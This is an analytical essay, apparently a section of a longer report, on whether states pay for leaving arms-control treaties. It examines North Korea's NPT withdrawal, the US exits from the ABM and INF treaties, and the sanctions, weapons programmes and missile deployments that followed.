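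The test is less decisive for North Korea, because Resolution 1718 mentions its withdrawal from the NPT as well as its nuclear test. Governments also described the purpose of the sanctions differently. According to the United Nations, Russia's representative told the Council that they were meant to bring North Korea back to the NPT and the six-party talks, while Britain's spoke of stopping the weapons programmes and changing the behaviour of the country's leaders.

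The wording of a resolution can also mislead. Fifteen governments negotiate a text that all of them can accept, and some may have motives they don't state. They can agree more easily on a nuclear test as the ground for a resolution than on withdrawal from a treaty that expressly permits it, so governments angered by an exit might still cite the test.

### When the punishment came

The timing test is whether the punishment began before the exit, soon after it, or only after something else had happened. It works best where governments had a chance to punish the exit alone and their response is on record, as in the spring of 2003.

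The IAEA's referral reached the Security Council in February 2003, and the Council first passed it to its members' experts, according to UN News' *Security Council refers IAEA letter on DPR of Korea to experts first*. The United States then sought a formal statement condemning North Korea for leaving the NPT, restarting its reactor and preparing to extract plutonium. RFE/RL (2003), an American-funded broadcaster, reported that China and Russia opposed a statement because they feared it would escalate the crisis. *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, records that China argued on 8 April, the day before the Council met, that criticism would "complicate" diplomacy. The Council adopted no statement, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Balks at U.S. Bid to Condemn N. Korea* (2003) attributed the failure to China.

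The United States had asked only for a statement, and had included two other complaints along with the withdrawal, but it still failed to get one. After the nuclear test, China voted for binding sanctions.

The Council had already taken a smaller step in July 2006, ten days after North Korea launched seven ballistic missiles. Resolution 1695, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Democratic People’s Republic of Korea’s Missile Launches* (2006), required governments to prevent trade in missile goods with North Korea and transfers of money to its weapons programmes. Its preamble deplored the withdrawal from the NPT, but the resolution contained no general asset freeze, travel ban or committee to oversee enforcement. Each time the Council tightened its measures in 2006, it did so within days of a new act by North Korea and more than three years after the withdrawal.

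The timing of the sanctions on Russia also suggests that they were a response to its conduct rather than to its leaving treaties. Western governments imposed the first large round in 2014, more than six years after Russia suspended the CFE Treaty, and the largest in 2022, more than a year before Russia formally withdrew. The United States imposed export limits over the INF Treaty thirteen months before either it or Russia suspended that treaty.

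Timing shows what triggered a punishment, but the trigger may be only part of the cause. Governments can resent an exit for years and wait for a better occasion to respond. North Korea's breach of its safeguards agreement also drew no UN sanctions until October 2006, though the breach presumably mattered to the Security Council. The test is more reliable when another state did something similar without leaving a treaty, which is why the Indian and Iranian cases matter so much.

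### Where the method fails

The cases are few, and the states differ in ways that could easily explain the results. The United States is powerful, and in 2003 North Korea had China to protect it in the Security Council. Some parts of the table have only one or two cases, so a single unusual one can change the conclusion. The table also counts only sanctions, and a state that escaped them could still lose information, face new weapons or find other governments less willing to sign agreements with it.

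North Korea had breached the NPT before it left, and the table includes no country that left the treaty while complying with it, so nobody knows how the Council would treat one that did. The Council might be more lenient, because the state would have broken no rule, or less lenient, because there would be no existing dispute that other governments hoped to settle by negotiation.

The most serious problem is that leaving a treaty can change what a state does next. Leaving the NPT ends a state's legal duty to accept inspections, and without inspectors it can more easily build a weapon. If leaving made a nuclear test more likely, some of the punishment for the test is an indirect result of leaving, and a comparison that holds conduct constant will miss it.

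A simple formula shows how much is at stake. Let *D* be the punishment for the exit itself and *S* the punishment for a nuclear test. Let *p* be the probability that the state tests if it stays in the treaty, and *q* the probability that it tests if it leaves. Then:

expected punishment caused by leaving = *D* + (*q* − *p*) × *S*

Suppose a test would bring sanctions costing $2 billion a year, and leaving raises the probability of a test from 30 to 80 per cent. Even if nobody punishes the exit itself, leaving adds $1 billion a year to the state's expected losses. The definition of exit cost used for the five treaties counts only *D*, because it compares states that otherwise acted the same.

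For North Korea the indirect part was probably smaller than it first appears, because the government had already removed the main practical obstacle to making plutonium by expelling the inspectors while it was still a member. Still, *p* and *q* are guesses for any real country, and leaving may have committed North Korea's leaders to a course they could otherwise have reversed.

### Treating exit and conduct as one plan

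Some governments have refused to judge a state's withdrawal separately from its other acts. In July 2006 the American representative, John Bolton, told the Security Council that it would be dangerous to look at North Korea's missile launches in isolation from its pursuit of nuclear weapons. He listed its withdrawal from the NPT, its expulsion of inspectors and its claim to possess nuclear weapons as parts of the same history. Britain's representative also cited the withdrawal as background to the launches. After North Korea's nuclear test, Argentina's representative listed the withdrawal among the acts that had endangered international peace.

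A good argument supports these statements. States usually leave a treaty because they want to do something it forbids, so a leader deciding whether to leave will weigh the consequences of the whole plan. It will matter little to that leader that the sanctions are formally for the test rather than for the withdrawal.

If this is right, the consequences of North Korea's plan include the collapse in exports described earlier, and warnings that leaving the NPT would be ruinous were broadly correct for a state that intended to test. The same reasoning has to apply to other states. The United States left the ABM Treaty to build missile defences that the treaty prohibited, and neither the exit nor the building led to sanctions. Both plans began with an exit, so the exit cannot explain why their consequences were so different. The difference has to come from what each state did next and how easily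 others could punish it.

The idea of a single plan also weakens the case for blaming the exit for the later punishment. If North Korea had already decided to test, it would probably have tested whether or not it left, so *p* and *q* would be nearly equal and the indirect cost would be close to zero. The indirect cost is large only if leaving made possible a test that would not otherwise have happened. Bolton's account, in which North Korea had secretly pursued the bomb for years before it left, fits better with a decision to test that came before the exit.

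It is therefore better to consider the consequences of the whole plan when predicting what will happen to a particular state, and to consider the exit separately when judging whether leaving a treaty in itself does a state much harm. But if an exit is an early sign of a forbidden programme, as the single-plan argument implies, the remaining members have reason to respond when the state gives notice, rather than wait as the Security Council did in 2003.

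Iran may soon provide another case. Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* reports that on 4 October 2026 a member of the Iranian parliament's board announced that withdrawal from the NPT was on the agenda, although the foreign ministry said Iran would keep its obligations while it remained a member. Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* quotes a senior legislator saying that members have already drafted the bills and await a decision by the state. If new sanctions came soon after a notice of withdrawal and before any nuclear test, they would be the best evidence so far that governments punish the exit itself. But governments may have little left to impose, because the United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026 and an American naval blockade followed, all while Iran was still in the treaty.

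## Weapons built after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States faced no sanctions for leaving the ABM Treaty in June 2002, so if leaving harmed it, the harm came mainly from the weapons Russia and China built afterwards. In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new Russian nuclear weapons and said they were a response to the American withdrawal. But the Soviet government had ordered work on one of them in 1987, when the treaty was still in force.

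### How missile defences affect offensive arsenals

A country deters a nuclear attack by being able to strike back after it. An attacker's missile defences threaten that ability, especially if the country has a small arsenal, because they only have to stop the warheads that survive the first attack.

Suppose a country has 200 warheads and fears that a surprise attack would destroy all but 20. Those 20 are enough to deter the attacker as long as they can reach its cities. The attacker then builds 100 interceptors, each with a 50 per cent chance of hitting its target, and plans to fire four at each incoming warhead. If the shots are independent, each warhead has about a 6 per cent chance (0.5⁴) of getting past all four. On average, only one or two of the 20 would arrive, and the chance that none would is more than one in four.

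To get about 20 warheads through again, the country needs 44 to survive. The first 25 use up all the interceptors, and the other 19 face no defence. At the same survival rate, it must own 440 warheads instead of 200, so the 100 interceptors give it a reason to build 240 more warheads. It could also add decoys, or build weapons that fly too low or turn too sharply for the interceptors to hit.

The same defence matters much less against a large arsenal. A country with 1,550 warheads would have 155 left after the surprise attack, and more than 130 of them would get through. China therefore has more reason than Russia to worry about a small American defence. Russia's complaints mostly concern what the United States might build later.

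Limits on defence and limits on offence were linked for this reason. The Congressional Research Service's *National Missile Defense* (2002) explains that Russia called the ABM Treaty the "cornerstone of strategic stability" and argued that the agreements on offensive weapons depended on it. In the late 1990s Russia refused the Clinton administration's requests to amend the treaty and warned that an American national missile defence would start a new arms race.

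### A mild reaction in 2001 and 2002

When the United States gave notice in December 2001, Putin reacted more calmly than those warnings had suggested. In a televised statement, translated in *Pres. Putin's Response to US ABM Withdrawal* (2001), he called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russia had long had a system for overcoming missile defences. He also proposed cutting each country's arsenal to between 1,500 and 2,200 warheads. The White House welcomed his assurance the same day in its *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001).

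Some Russian officials were more worried. Anatoly Kvashnin, the chief of the General Staff, warned that the US withdrawal could lead to "a new spiral in the arms race", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US arms move could spark political fallout for Putin*.

On 24 May 2002, three weeks before the American withdrawal took effect, Putin and President George W. Bush signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, usually called the Moscow Treaty. It required each country to reduce its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. According to STAR Site, a Russian arms control website, the lower house of Russia's parliament said the treaty helped to limit the damage from the withdrawal.

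Russia's only formal response was to announce on 14 June, the day after the exit took effect, that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. The two countries had signed that treaty in 1993 but never brought it into force. International law still required them not to undermine its purpose before then, and Russia renounced this duty. Its statement, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II, June 13/14* (2002), also blamed the United States for refusing to ratify START II. The Senate had in fact approved the original treaty in 1996, but Congress never voted on a package of additions from 1997.

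The Arms Control Association's *START II and Its Extension Protocol At a Glance* (2003) sets out what the treaty would have required:

- no more than 3,000 to 3,500 deployed strategic warheads on each side by the end of 2007, of which at most 1,750 could be on submarines
- no land-based intercontinental missiles with multiple warheads
- the destruction of all of Russia's SS-18s, its heaviest missiles

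The Moscow Treaty went further than the first of these limits but omitted the other two. The ban on multiple warheads was the greater loss. A single attacking warhead can destroy a land-based missile that carries several, which gives both sides a reason to fire first in a crisis. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush called such missiles the most destabilising strategic weapons. His son's administration seemed indifferent, and its State Department spokesman said the president was "not terribly concerned" about how Russia deployed its warheads.

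Leaving the ABM Treaty caused only a small part of this loss. *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II* (Boese, 2002) called Russia's announcement "more symbolic than substantive", because START II was already unlikely to take effect. Russia had ratified it in 2000 but said it would take effect only if the United States approved the 1997 package. If the United States had stayed in the ABM Treaty without approving the package, START II would still not have taken effect. Leaving ended any chance that it would, and Russia could now keep its ageing SS-18s in service instead of paying for many new single-warhead missiles.

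The Arms Control Association reported that the ABM Treaty's end "met largely with silence", perhaps because Russia did not expect the United States to deploy a national missile defence soon. Bellona (2002), a Norwegian environmental group, quoted a Russian official who said there was no need to retaliate because the American system existed only "in virtual space". The American deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, expressed "full confidence" in an article published on 14 June that the exit would not cause an arms race with Russia, and for several years he seemed to be right.

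### The weapons Putin presented in 2018

On 1 March 2018 Putin told the Russian parliament about new strategic weapons that he said Russia was creating in response to the American withdrawal and the missile defences that followed (full text in RFE/RL's *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech*). He complained that the United States was adding interceptors without limit, with sites in Alaska, California and Romania, another nearly finished in Poland, and more on ships. He said that if Russia did nothing, the United States would eventually be able to intercept all Russian missiles.

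He described five nuclear-capable weapons in some detail:

- Sarmat, a heavy intercontinental ballistic missile
- Avangard, a glider that a ballistic missile carries to the edge of space, after which it manoeuvres through the atmosphere at more than twenty times the speed of sound
- a nuclear-powered cruise missile with almost unlimited range
- a nuclear-powered underwater drone
- Kinzhal, a missile launched from aircraft, with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres

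Ordinary ballistic warheads coast through space on a predictable curve, so an interceptor can meet them. Avangard, the cruise missile and the drone do not follow that curve.

In *The U.S. Exit From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, Acton (2021), a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, largely accepts Putin's explanation. He writes that history appears to support it because Russia first tested the glider in about 2004, two years after the United States left the treaty.

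### Checking the dates

The date work began on a weapon helps show whether the US withdrawal prompted it, since leaving a treaty cannot have started a programme that was already under way. What the weapon replaced also matters, because states replace old missiles whether or not a treaty has ended. If the weapon was built to counter missile defence, its design should suit that purpose.

| Weapon | Dated milestones | What it replaced | Does missile defence explain the design? |
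|---|---|---|---|
| Avangard | Ordered in 1987; first flight in 1990 | Ordinary warheads on some existing missiles | Yes, but the original concern was an American plan of 1983 |
| Sarmat | Ejection test reported in December 2017 | Voevoda, the Soviet missile known in the West as the SS-18 | Partly |
| Nuclear-powered cruise missile | Test flight in late 2017, according to Putin | No comparable Russian weapon | Largely |
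| Underwater drone | Power unit finished years of tests in December 2017 | No comparable Russian weapon | Partly. Putin also described it as a weapon against ships and coasts |
| Kinzhal | Trial service from December 2017 | No weapon that Putin named | Only regional defences, because of its range |

Avangard has the longest history. According to Dvorkin (2016), in *Hypersonic Threats*, the Soviet government ordered the glider on 9 February 1987 as one of its answers to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for missile defences on the ground, at sea, in the air and in space. Dvorkin, a retired Russian major general, thinks the designers probably chose its flight path to avoid interceptors in orbit, which the United States never deployed.

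*Project 4202 test record* (2016), on Pavel Podvig's website about Russian nuclear forces, lists known and suspected test flights in 1990, 1991, 1992, June 2001 and February 2004. The first took place fourteen years before the date Acton gives, and the 2001 flight came almost six months before the United States gave notice that it would leave the treaty. *Avangard*, a profile from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says that research stopped around 1991 and that the manufacturer reportedly revived the project in the mid-1990s.

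Some evidence also suggests that the exit revived the project. The Jamestown Foundation's *Complexities and Challenges of Russia’s Avangard Hypersonic Glide Reentry Vehicle* records that Putin called for a hypersonic glider in 2002, the year the United States left the treaty. It dates the first explicit mention of the current programme to 2007, and suggests that President Medvedev's visit to the manufacturer in 2009 spurred development. The exit may well have helped persuade the government to pay for a finished weapon, although it did not start Russia's work on gliders.

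The 2001 flight also shows a weakness in relying on dates. Putin said in December 2001 that the American notice had not surprised him, because American leaders had spoken of leaving many times. A government can respond to an exit before it happens, so a decision made in 2000 or 2001 might still be a reaction to it, though one made in 1987 could not be.

Sarmat mainly replaces the SS-18, which was already old in 2002, so Russia would have needed either a successor or a smaller force anyway. Missile defence does explain some of Sarmat's features. Putin said that its engines burn for only a short time after launch, which makes it harder to intercept, and that it can attack over the South Pole, which would avoid defences facing north. The better argument for connecting Sarmat with the US exit is that START II would have abolished the SS-18 and banned any land-based successor with multiple warheads.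 But START II had little prospect of taking effect even before the United States left the ABM Treaty.

The nuclear-powered cruise missile and the drone are more plausible as responses to missile defence, since neither follows a ballistic path or replaces an older Russian weapon. Their known milestones come long after 2002, although tests in 2017 are weak evidence of when work began. The idea behind the cruise missile is older. Stephen Schwartz, who wrote a book on the cost of American nuclear weapons, told RFE/RL that the missile resembled a weapon the United States tested in the 1950s and 1960s.

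Of these weapons, Kinzhal has the weakest connection to the American withdrawal. The ABM Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles, and Kinzhal's range suits it to attacking ships and regional targets rather than the American mainland.

Putin had reasons to exaggerate the link. He told parliament that the new weapons were not left over from the Soviet Union, though he admitted that their designers used some Soviet ideas. His denial is misleading at best for Avangard. He also said that every Russian intercontinental missile already carried equipment for overcoming defences, which implies that Russia did not need new weapons to get past the interceptors that existed in 2018. He said that nobody had listened to Russia before and added, "So listen now," which suggests that he wanted the weapons partly for bargaining.

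### How much danger the weapons added

The Russian weapons probably added little to the danger to the United States, because Russia could already destroy it with ordinary warheads. The Moscow Times (2020) judged that Avangard had minimal strategic effect, because Russia had built it to defeat a defence that did not yet exist.

Russia did not deploy more warheads after the United States left the ABM Treaty. In 2010 the two countries signed New START, which capped each at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, and in February 2018 both declared that they were complying. The cap was less than half of what START II would have allowed, although the treaties count warheads differently. Russia suspended New START in 2023, more than twenty years after the ABM exit and a year after Russia invaded Ukraine, so the exit was at most a distant cause of the suspension.

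So there was an arms race in new kinds of weapon, but not in the number of warheads Russia deployed. The new weapons could still cause problems. They are harder to include in future agreements, and a weapon that adds little today might matter more if the United States built a defence that could stop ordinary missiles.

### China's larger arsenal

China never joined the ABM Treaty, but its arsenal was small, so it had more to fear from American defences than Russia did. According to Acton, it had put multiple warheads on some of its intercontinental missiles by 2021. That summer it twice tested a weapon that enters orbit before releasing a glider. Such a weapon can approach from directions that the defences do not cover.

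In 2020, the American general then responsible for defending North America argued that China was building up its forces to be sure that the weapons left to it after an American first strike could penetrate American defences. This is the situation in the example of the country with 200 warheads, and it makes missile defence a believable motive. But the general's explanation also includes the first strike, which would give China reason to build more missiles, and to protect them better, even if the United States had no interceptors.

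The timing is weaker evidence that the exit led to China's weapons than to Russia's. Dvorkin counts six Chinese glider tests in just under two years from 2014, more than a decade after the exit. By then the United States had tested its own gliders, from a programme that Lockheed Martin began in 2003 for fast non-nuclear strikes rather than missile defence. China may have been copying American technology or responding to the threat of such strikes. It had also become much richer since 2002 and could afford a larger arsenal.

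China's nuclear build-up has changed American planning, whatever its cause. Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, said in September 2025 that American specialists in both parties now agreed that the United States needed more nuclear weapons to deter "two nuclear peers at the same time". If missile defence caused even a modest share of China's build-up, that share may have done the United States more harm than all the weapons in Putin's speech, because Russia was already a nuclear peer and China was not.

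### What the United States gained

The United States left the treaty to defend itself against countries such as North Korea and Iran. It began building interceptor silos in Alaska the day after Wolfowitz's article appeared. Leaving also allowed it to test interceptors at sea and develop defences with its allies, both of which the treaty had prohibited.

By December 2021 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, and the system had hit its target in 11 of 19 tests. If the interceptors did as well in war, and each shot were independent, four of them would stop a single warhead about 97 per cent of the time. With four assigned to each warhead, all 44 could engage 11 warheads.

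Acton gives good reasons to think the real figure would be much lower. No test had involved a target as fast as a North Korean missile aimed at the mainland United States, or more than one intercontinental missile at a time, and none appeared to have used realistic decoys. The only night test failed. The shots would also not be independent, since a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the next three.

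The United States spent tens of billions of dollars on homeland defence over those twenty years. Leaving the treaty permitted this spending but did not require it, so the money was not a cost of leaving. It still has to be weighed against whatever protection the system provides. That protection is worth something if it makes a North Korean leader less confident that a small attack would succeed.

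Supporters of missile defence are also dissatisfied with the result. Michaela Dodge, a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, said in 2025 that the country's defences were still inadequate almost a quarter of a century after it left the treaty, in remarks the institute published in *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (2026). She blames a belief, which outlived the treaty, that mutual vulnerability between countries is stabilising, while Acton blames physics, engineering, management and budgets.

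The freedom gained in 2002 may matter more in future. For two decades American policy was to deter Russian and Chinese attacks by threatening retaliation, and to use homeland defences only against smaller arsenals. In 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger system, now called Golden Dome, to protect the country from Russian and Chinese missiles as well. The plan includes interceptors in space, which the ABM Treaty banned. If the treaty had still been in force, though, Trump could have left it with six months' notice, so the 2002 exit mainly made this option available sooner.

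### Whether staying would have prevented the weapons

Acton concludes that leaving the treaty was a serious mistake, because it fuelled arms races with Russia and China in return for defences that do not work. Speakers at the National Institute for Public Policy dispute this reasoning. David Trachtenberg, a former defence official, called it a myth that the United States mainly drives its adversaries' weapons programmes and that they will show restraint if it does. Dodge also rejected the idea that American actions "solely drive" these programmes.

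These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Acton does not claim that American decisions alone caused the Russian and Chinese weapons. Dodge could be right that American restraint would not have stopped those programmes, even if leaving the treaty made them larger.

The glider's history supports part of each argument. The Soviet Union ordered it after the ABM Treaty had been in force for more than fourteen years, so American membership did not prevent it. But the Soviet Union ordered it in response to an American plan for missile defence, which supports Acton's view that such defences provoke new weapons. It is harder to tell whether leaving the treaty provoked more new weapons than building defences within it would have.

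Acton himself points out that the treaty allowed up to 100 interceptors in North Dakota, more than twice as many as the United States had deployed by 2021. He thinks they would have worked about as well, or as badly, against North Korea. Ivanov, Russia's foreign minister when the United States left, says in *After Ditching the INF Treaty, the U.S. Risks Further Isolation* (2018) that the United States was in effect forced to keep to the treaty's terms because it lacked the technology and money for a full defence. If they are right, Russia and China would have faced a similar number of interceptors either way, and much of their response cannot be attributed to the withdrawal. Both may overstate the similarity, since the national system American officials planned in the late 1990s would have exceeded the treaty's terms.

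Leaving the treaty did remove the limits on the missile defences the United States could build next. New strategic weapons can take more than a decade to develop, so Russian and Chinese planners have to prepare for the defences they may face by then, and after 2002 no treaty limited those. This is the most plausible way the exit itself led them to build new weapons, and it fits Putin's complaint about the uncontrolled growth of American missile defences. It probably accounts for some of the money Russia spent on Avangard, the cruise missile and the drone. But the treaty allowed withdrawal on six months' notice, so it could never have assured Russia of limits for much longer than that, and a cautious Russian planner would have wanted some protection against an American exit long before it came.

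## Missile deployments after the end of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019, saying Russia had already built a missile the treaty banned. By late 2026 the United States had sent new ground-launched missile systems to the Philippines and Japan, and Russia had stationed a new missile in Belarus. These deployments add little danger to American territory, but they matter much more to American allies within range of Russia or China.

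### Russia's 9M729 missile

Russia began developing the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile, in the mid-2000s, according to DW's *Russia's controversial 9M729 missile system*, which cites Dan Coats, then the American director of national intelligence. Coats explained in a statement from his office how Russia had disguised the tests. The treaty let a country test longer-range missiles from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to base them elsewhere, such as on ships or aircraft. Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either test might have looked lawful by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

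American officials first complained about the missile in 2013. They had raised it with Russia more than thirty times by December 2018, according to the US State Department's *Russia's Violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). Russia denied for more than four years that the missile existed, then acknowledged it but claimed its range was below 500 kilometres. The treaty's commission for such disputes met in November 2016 but made no progress, the Congressional Research Service reports. Meanwhile, by the American account, Russia deployed several battalions with the missile.

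Russia also had complaints, mainly about American missile defence bases in Romania and Poland, whose launchers resemble those that fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships. Arbatov, a Russian arms control specialist, argued in 2018 that inspections could settle both disputes. Russian inspectors would check what the launchers in Romania contained, and American inspectors would measure the 9M729's launch tubes or fuel sections to judge its range. He expected fierce resistance in both countries.

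Neither the United States nor Russia tried seriously to save the treaty after President Trump said in October 2018 that he planned to "terminate" it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month*. Germany's foreign minister was among the first to criticise the announcement, but when the withdrawal took effect in August 2019, NATO said its members fully supported it.

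### Whether the treaty had anything left to protect

NTD's *US Formally Withdraws From Missile Treaty With Russia* reports that Trump defended the withdrawal by saying the United States could not be the only country "unilaterally bound by this treaty". In Eurasia Group's *The end of a US-Russia arms treaty spells long-term trouble* (2019), Ian Bremmer, the president of a political risk firm, found this reasonable up to a point, because a treaty is of little use if one side refuses to keep it. On this argument, the withdrawal lifted a limit that only the United States was observing, so leaving would have done the country little or no harm and might even have helped it.

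The argument is mostly right about the 9M729, but it treats a partial violation as if Russia had abandoned the treaty altogether. While the treaty was in force, Russia hid the missile's purpose and denied breaking the rules. It could not easily have done the same with the large new ballistic missile that it later fired in combat and showed on television. The treaty probably still discouraged Russia from openly building other banned missiles.

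This restraint probably would not have lasted much longer. After invading Ukraine, Russia suspended even New START, which it valued more. Staying in the INF Treaty might have let the United States delay Russia's next missile by a few years, but it would have had to keep forgoing ground-launched missiles of its own.

China gave the United States another reason to leave, apart from Russian cheating. The treaty did not bind China, which had built a large force of ground-based conventional missiles that could hit American ships and bases in East Asia. According to a 2019 commentary from Rice University's Baker Institute, the United States could respond with missiles on ships and aircraft, but the treaty kept it from placing them on land. The Trump administration said it wanted a wider agreement that included China, but China refused.

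Kortunov (2018) noticed in *U.S. Withdrawal From the INF Treaty* that American officials criticised the treaty most often for failing to limit China. This suggests that the United States might have wanted to leave even if Russia had complied. The day after the withdrawal took effect, the new defence secretary, Mark Esper, said he wanted to put intermediate-range missiles in Asia quickly, according to NDTV's *Inf Missile Treaty*.

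### What each country tested and deployed

The United States started preparing before it left the treaty. It began research on ground-launched missiles in 2017, and the US Department of Defense (2019) described this research as compliant with the treaty. The Arms Control Association reports that before the withdrawal took effect, the department asked Congress for nearly $100 million to develop three systems that would exceed the treaty's range limits. The first American test beyond 500 kilometres followed in August 2019, the month the treaty ended.

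The main deployments came several years later.

| Date | Country | Event | Range of the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | United States | Typhon launcher arrives in the Philippines | Up to about 1,600 km |
| November 2024 | Russia | Oreshnik missile strikes Dnipro, Ukraine | Probably about 3,500 km |
| August to November 2025 | United States | First Typhon deployment to Japan | Up to about 1,600 km |
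| December 2025 | Russia | Oreshnik goes on combat duty in Belarus | Probably about 3,500 km |
| Summer 2026 | United States | Typhon returns to Japan | Up to about 1,600 km |

Typhon is a ground-based launcher for two existing Navy missiles. According to Military Times' *US Army long-range fires make a splash on the frontline with China* (2026), it can fire SM-6 missiles at ships and aircraft a few hundred miles away, and Tomahawks at land targets up to 1,000 miles away. The US Army has created four Typhon batteries, the first in January 2024.

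The US Typhon launcher that arrived in the Philippines in 2024 was still there in October 2026. On 5 May 2026 it fired a Tomahawk from Tacloban, in the central Philippines, at a target about 600 kilometres away on the main northern island (Chavez 2026, *US Army fires Tomahawk missile from new Typhon launcher during Philippines drill*). The United States had agreed that February to send more launchers (Gomez 2026, *US to send more missile launchers to the Philippines despite China’s alarm*).

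The United States first sent its Typhon mid-range missile system to Japan in August 2025 for an exercise the next month, and withdrew it in November. It returned the system to Japan in the summer of 2026 and moved it in October to storage at Kadena, an American air base on Okinawa. American officials told Japan that the deployment was not meant to be permanent but gave no end date. The mayor of Kadena called the plan intolerable and demanded that the governments drop it, according to World Journal's *日防衛省：美軍「堤豐」中程飛彈系統 已運抵沖繩嘉手納基地*.

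In July 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would station Typhon in Germany until European countries had their own long-range missiles. The Trump administration effectively shelved the plan in May 2026 (Defense News, *German defense minister laments long-range strike 'gap' caused by planned US drawdown*, 2026). That September in California, the battery meant for Europe fired its first Tomahawk.

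Germany now plans to buy the weapons instead. Chancellor Friedrich Merz announced in July 2026 that the United States had agreed to sell it Tomahawks and, according to German government sources, Typhon launchers. Military Times' *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (2026) reports that the number is classified. According to internal documents cited in Großwald's *Pistorius and Hegseth Sign a Statement of Intent on US Arms Production* (2026), the first missile will arrive in 2031 rather than 2029.

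Russia's Oreshnik is a mobile ballistic missile that can carry up to six nuclear warheads. In the attack on Dnipro, Russia fired one loaded with 36 inert metal darts at a factory (Lewis, 2025, *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*). President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus said the system went on duty in his country on 17 December 2025, and Russia's defence ministry confirmed it on 30 December.

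Russia still had the Oreshnik missile in Belarus in late 2026, but outsiders know little about the size of the force. Lukashenko spoke of no more than ten systems. *Zelenskyj varuje*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz, states that new railway facilities at the likely base suit only two or three launchers, and that nobody has publicly confirmed whether complete missiles are there. In September 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence chief said that parts of a Russian brigade equipped with Oreshnik were in Belarus. *Oreshnik Missile in Belarus* (2026), Belarus Partisan's comparison of the published reports, found no separate confirmation of his claim.

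The likely base in Belarus is a former airfield only five kilometres from the Russian border, so Russia could hit almost the same targets from its own territory. The deployment is therefore better understood as a political signal to Poland, Lithuania and Ukraine, which all border Belarus.

### Which weapons the exit made possible

The dates help to distinguish weapons begun before the treaty ended from those begun afterward, as they did for the weapons Putin presented in 2018. But leaving a treaty can also allow a country to finish and deploy a weapon it was already studying.

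| Weapon | Had work begun before August 2019? | Would the INF Treaty have banned it? | Reason a government has given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9M729 | Yes, in the mid-2000s | Yes, by the American account | Russia said the missile complied with the treaty |
| Typhon with Tomahawks | In part. American research on ground-launched missiles began in 2017, and the Tomahawk is much older | Yes | Russia's violation at first, later also China's missiles |
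| Oreshnik | In part. Russia developed it from an earlier missile, the RS-26 | Yes, at its estimated range | Belarus cites a military build-up in European Union states |
| Japan's Type-25 | Japan adopted the policy behind it in 2022 | No. Japan was not a party | The ability to strike back at an attacker |

Typhon depended most clearly on the US withdrawal from the treaty. As a party, the United States could not have deployed such a launcher or sold it to Germany.

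Russia may have developed Oreshnik in response to the exit itself, but not in response to the American plan for Germany. The United States announced that plan only four months before Russia fired the missile, and four months is far too short a time to develop a ballistic missile. Bremmer reported in February 2019 that Russia's defence ministry had already promised new land-based missiles of the kind the treaty banned. Russian engineers could take much of what they needed from the RS-26, and the end of the treaty removed the legal obstacle to doing so.

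Governments have also blamed their own deployments on each other. The US Department of Defense called its new missiles "a prudent response to Russia's actions" in 2019. Russia cited American deployments when it ended a moratorium on such missiles in 2025. In November 2026, Belarus's foreign minister, Maxim Ryzhenkov, called the deployment of Oreshnik in his country a forced response to militarisation in the European Union (Mironov, 2026, *В МИД Белоруссии объяснили размещение "Орешника" в республике*).

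These explanations are convenient for the governments giving them, and some don't fit where the missiles were sent. If the American missiles were mainly a response to the 9M729, Europe would have been the obvious place for them. The United States sent them to Asia and cancelled the only deployment it had planned for Europe. China was probably the stronger motive from the beginning, or soon became so.

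### What people predicted in 2018 and 2019

The United States has not deployed intermediate-range nuclear forces in Poland, the Baltic states or Romania. Arbatov had expected it to deploy them there, where they could strike beyond the Ural Mountains. The Baker Institute predicted more accurately that an arms race in Europe would take years to develop, because the American programmes were at an early stage and faced opposition in Congress.

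Europe now has a competition in long-range missiles. Besides Oreshnik and the German purchase, six European countries are working on a joint strike programme, and Britain and Germany are developing weapons with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres. But the INF Treaty never bound Britain or Germany, so they could have built these weapons while it was in force. The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, dates the joint work with Britain to 2023, the year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and four years after the treaty ended. The war explains the European programmes much better than the American withdrawal does.

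The deployments also remain small by Cold War standards. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty, whereas the US Army has four Typhon batteries and Belarus expects at most ten Oreshnik systems. These figures are not directly comparable, because a launcher can fire more than one missile, but the gap is still large. Kortunov expected no race for sheer numbers, and so far there has been none between the United States and Russia. That may soon change, since Putin has said that Oreshnik is in serial production.

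Doubts about whether allies would host American missiles proved largely wrong. The Baker Institute thought it far from clear that any European country would agree, and saw the same difficulty in Asia. Germany agreed to host them in 2024, but the United States later withdrew the plan. The Philippines has kept the Typhon missile system for more than thirty months, and Defense Daily's *Lockheed Martin Typhon Passes Two and a Half Years in Philippine Inventory* quotes an American general saying the Philippine armed forces asked for it.

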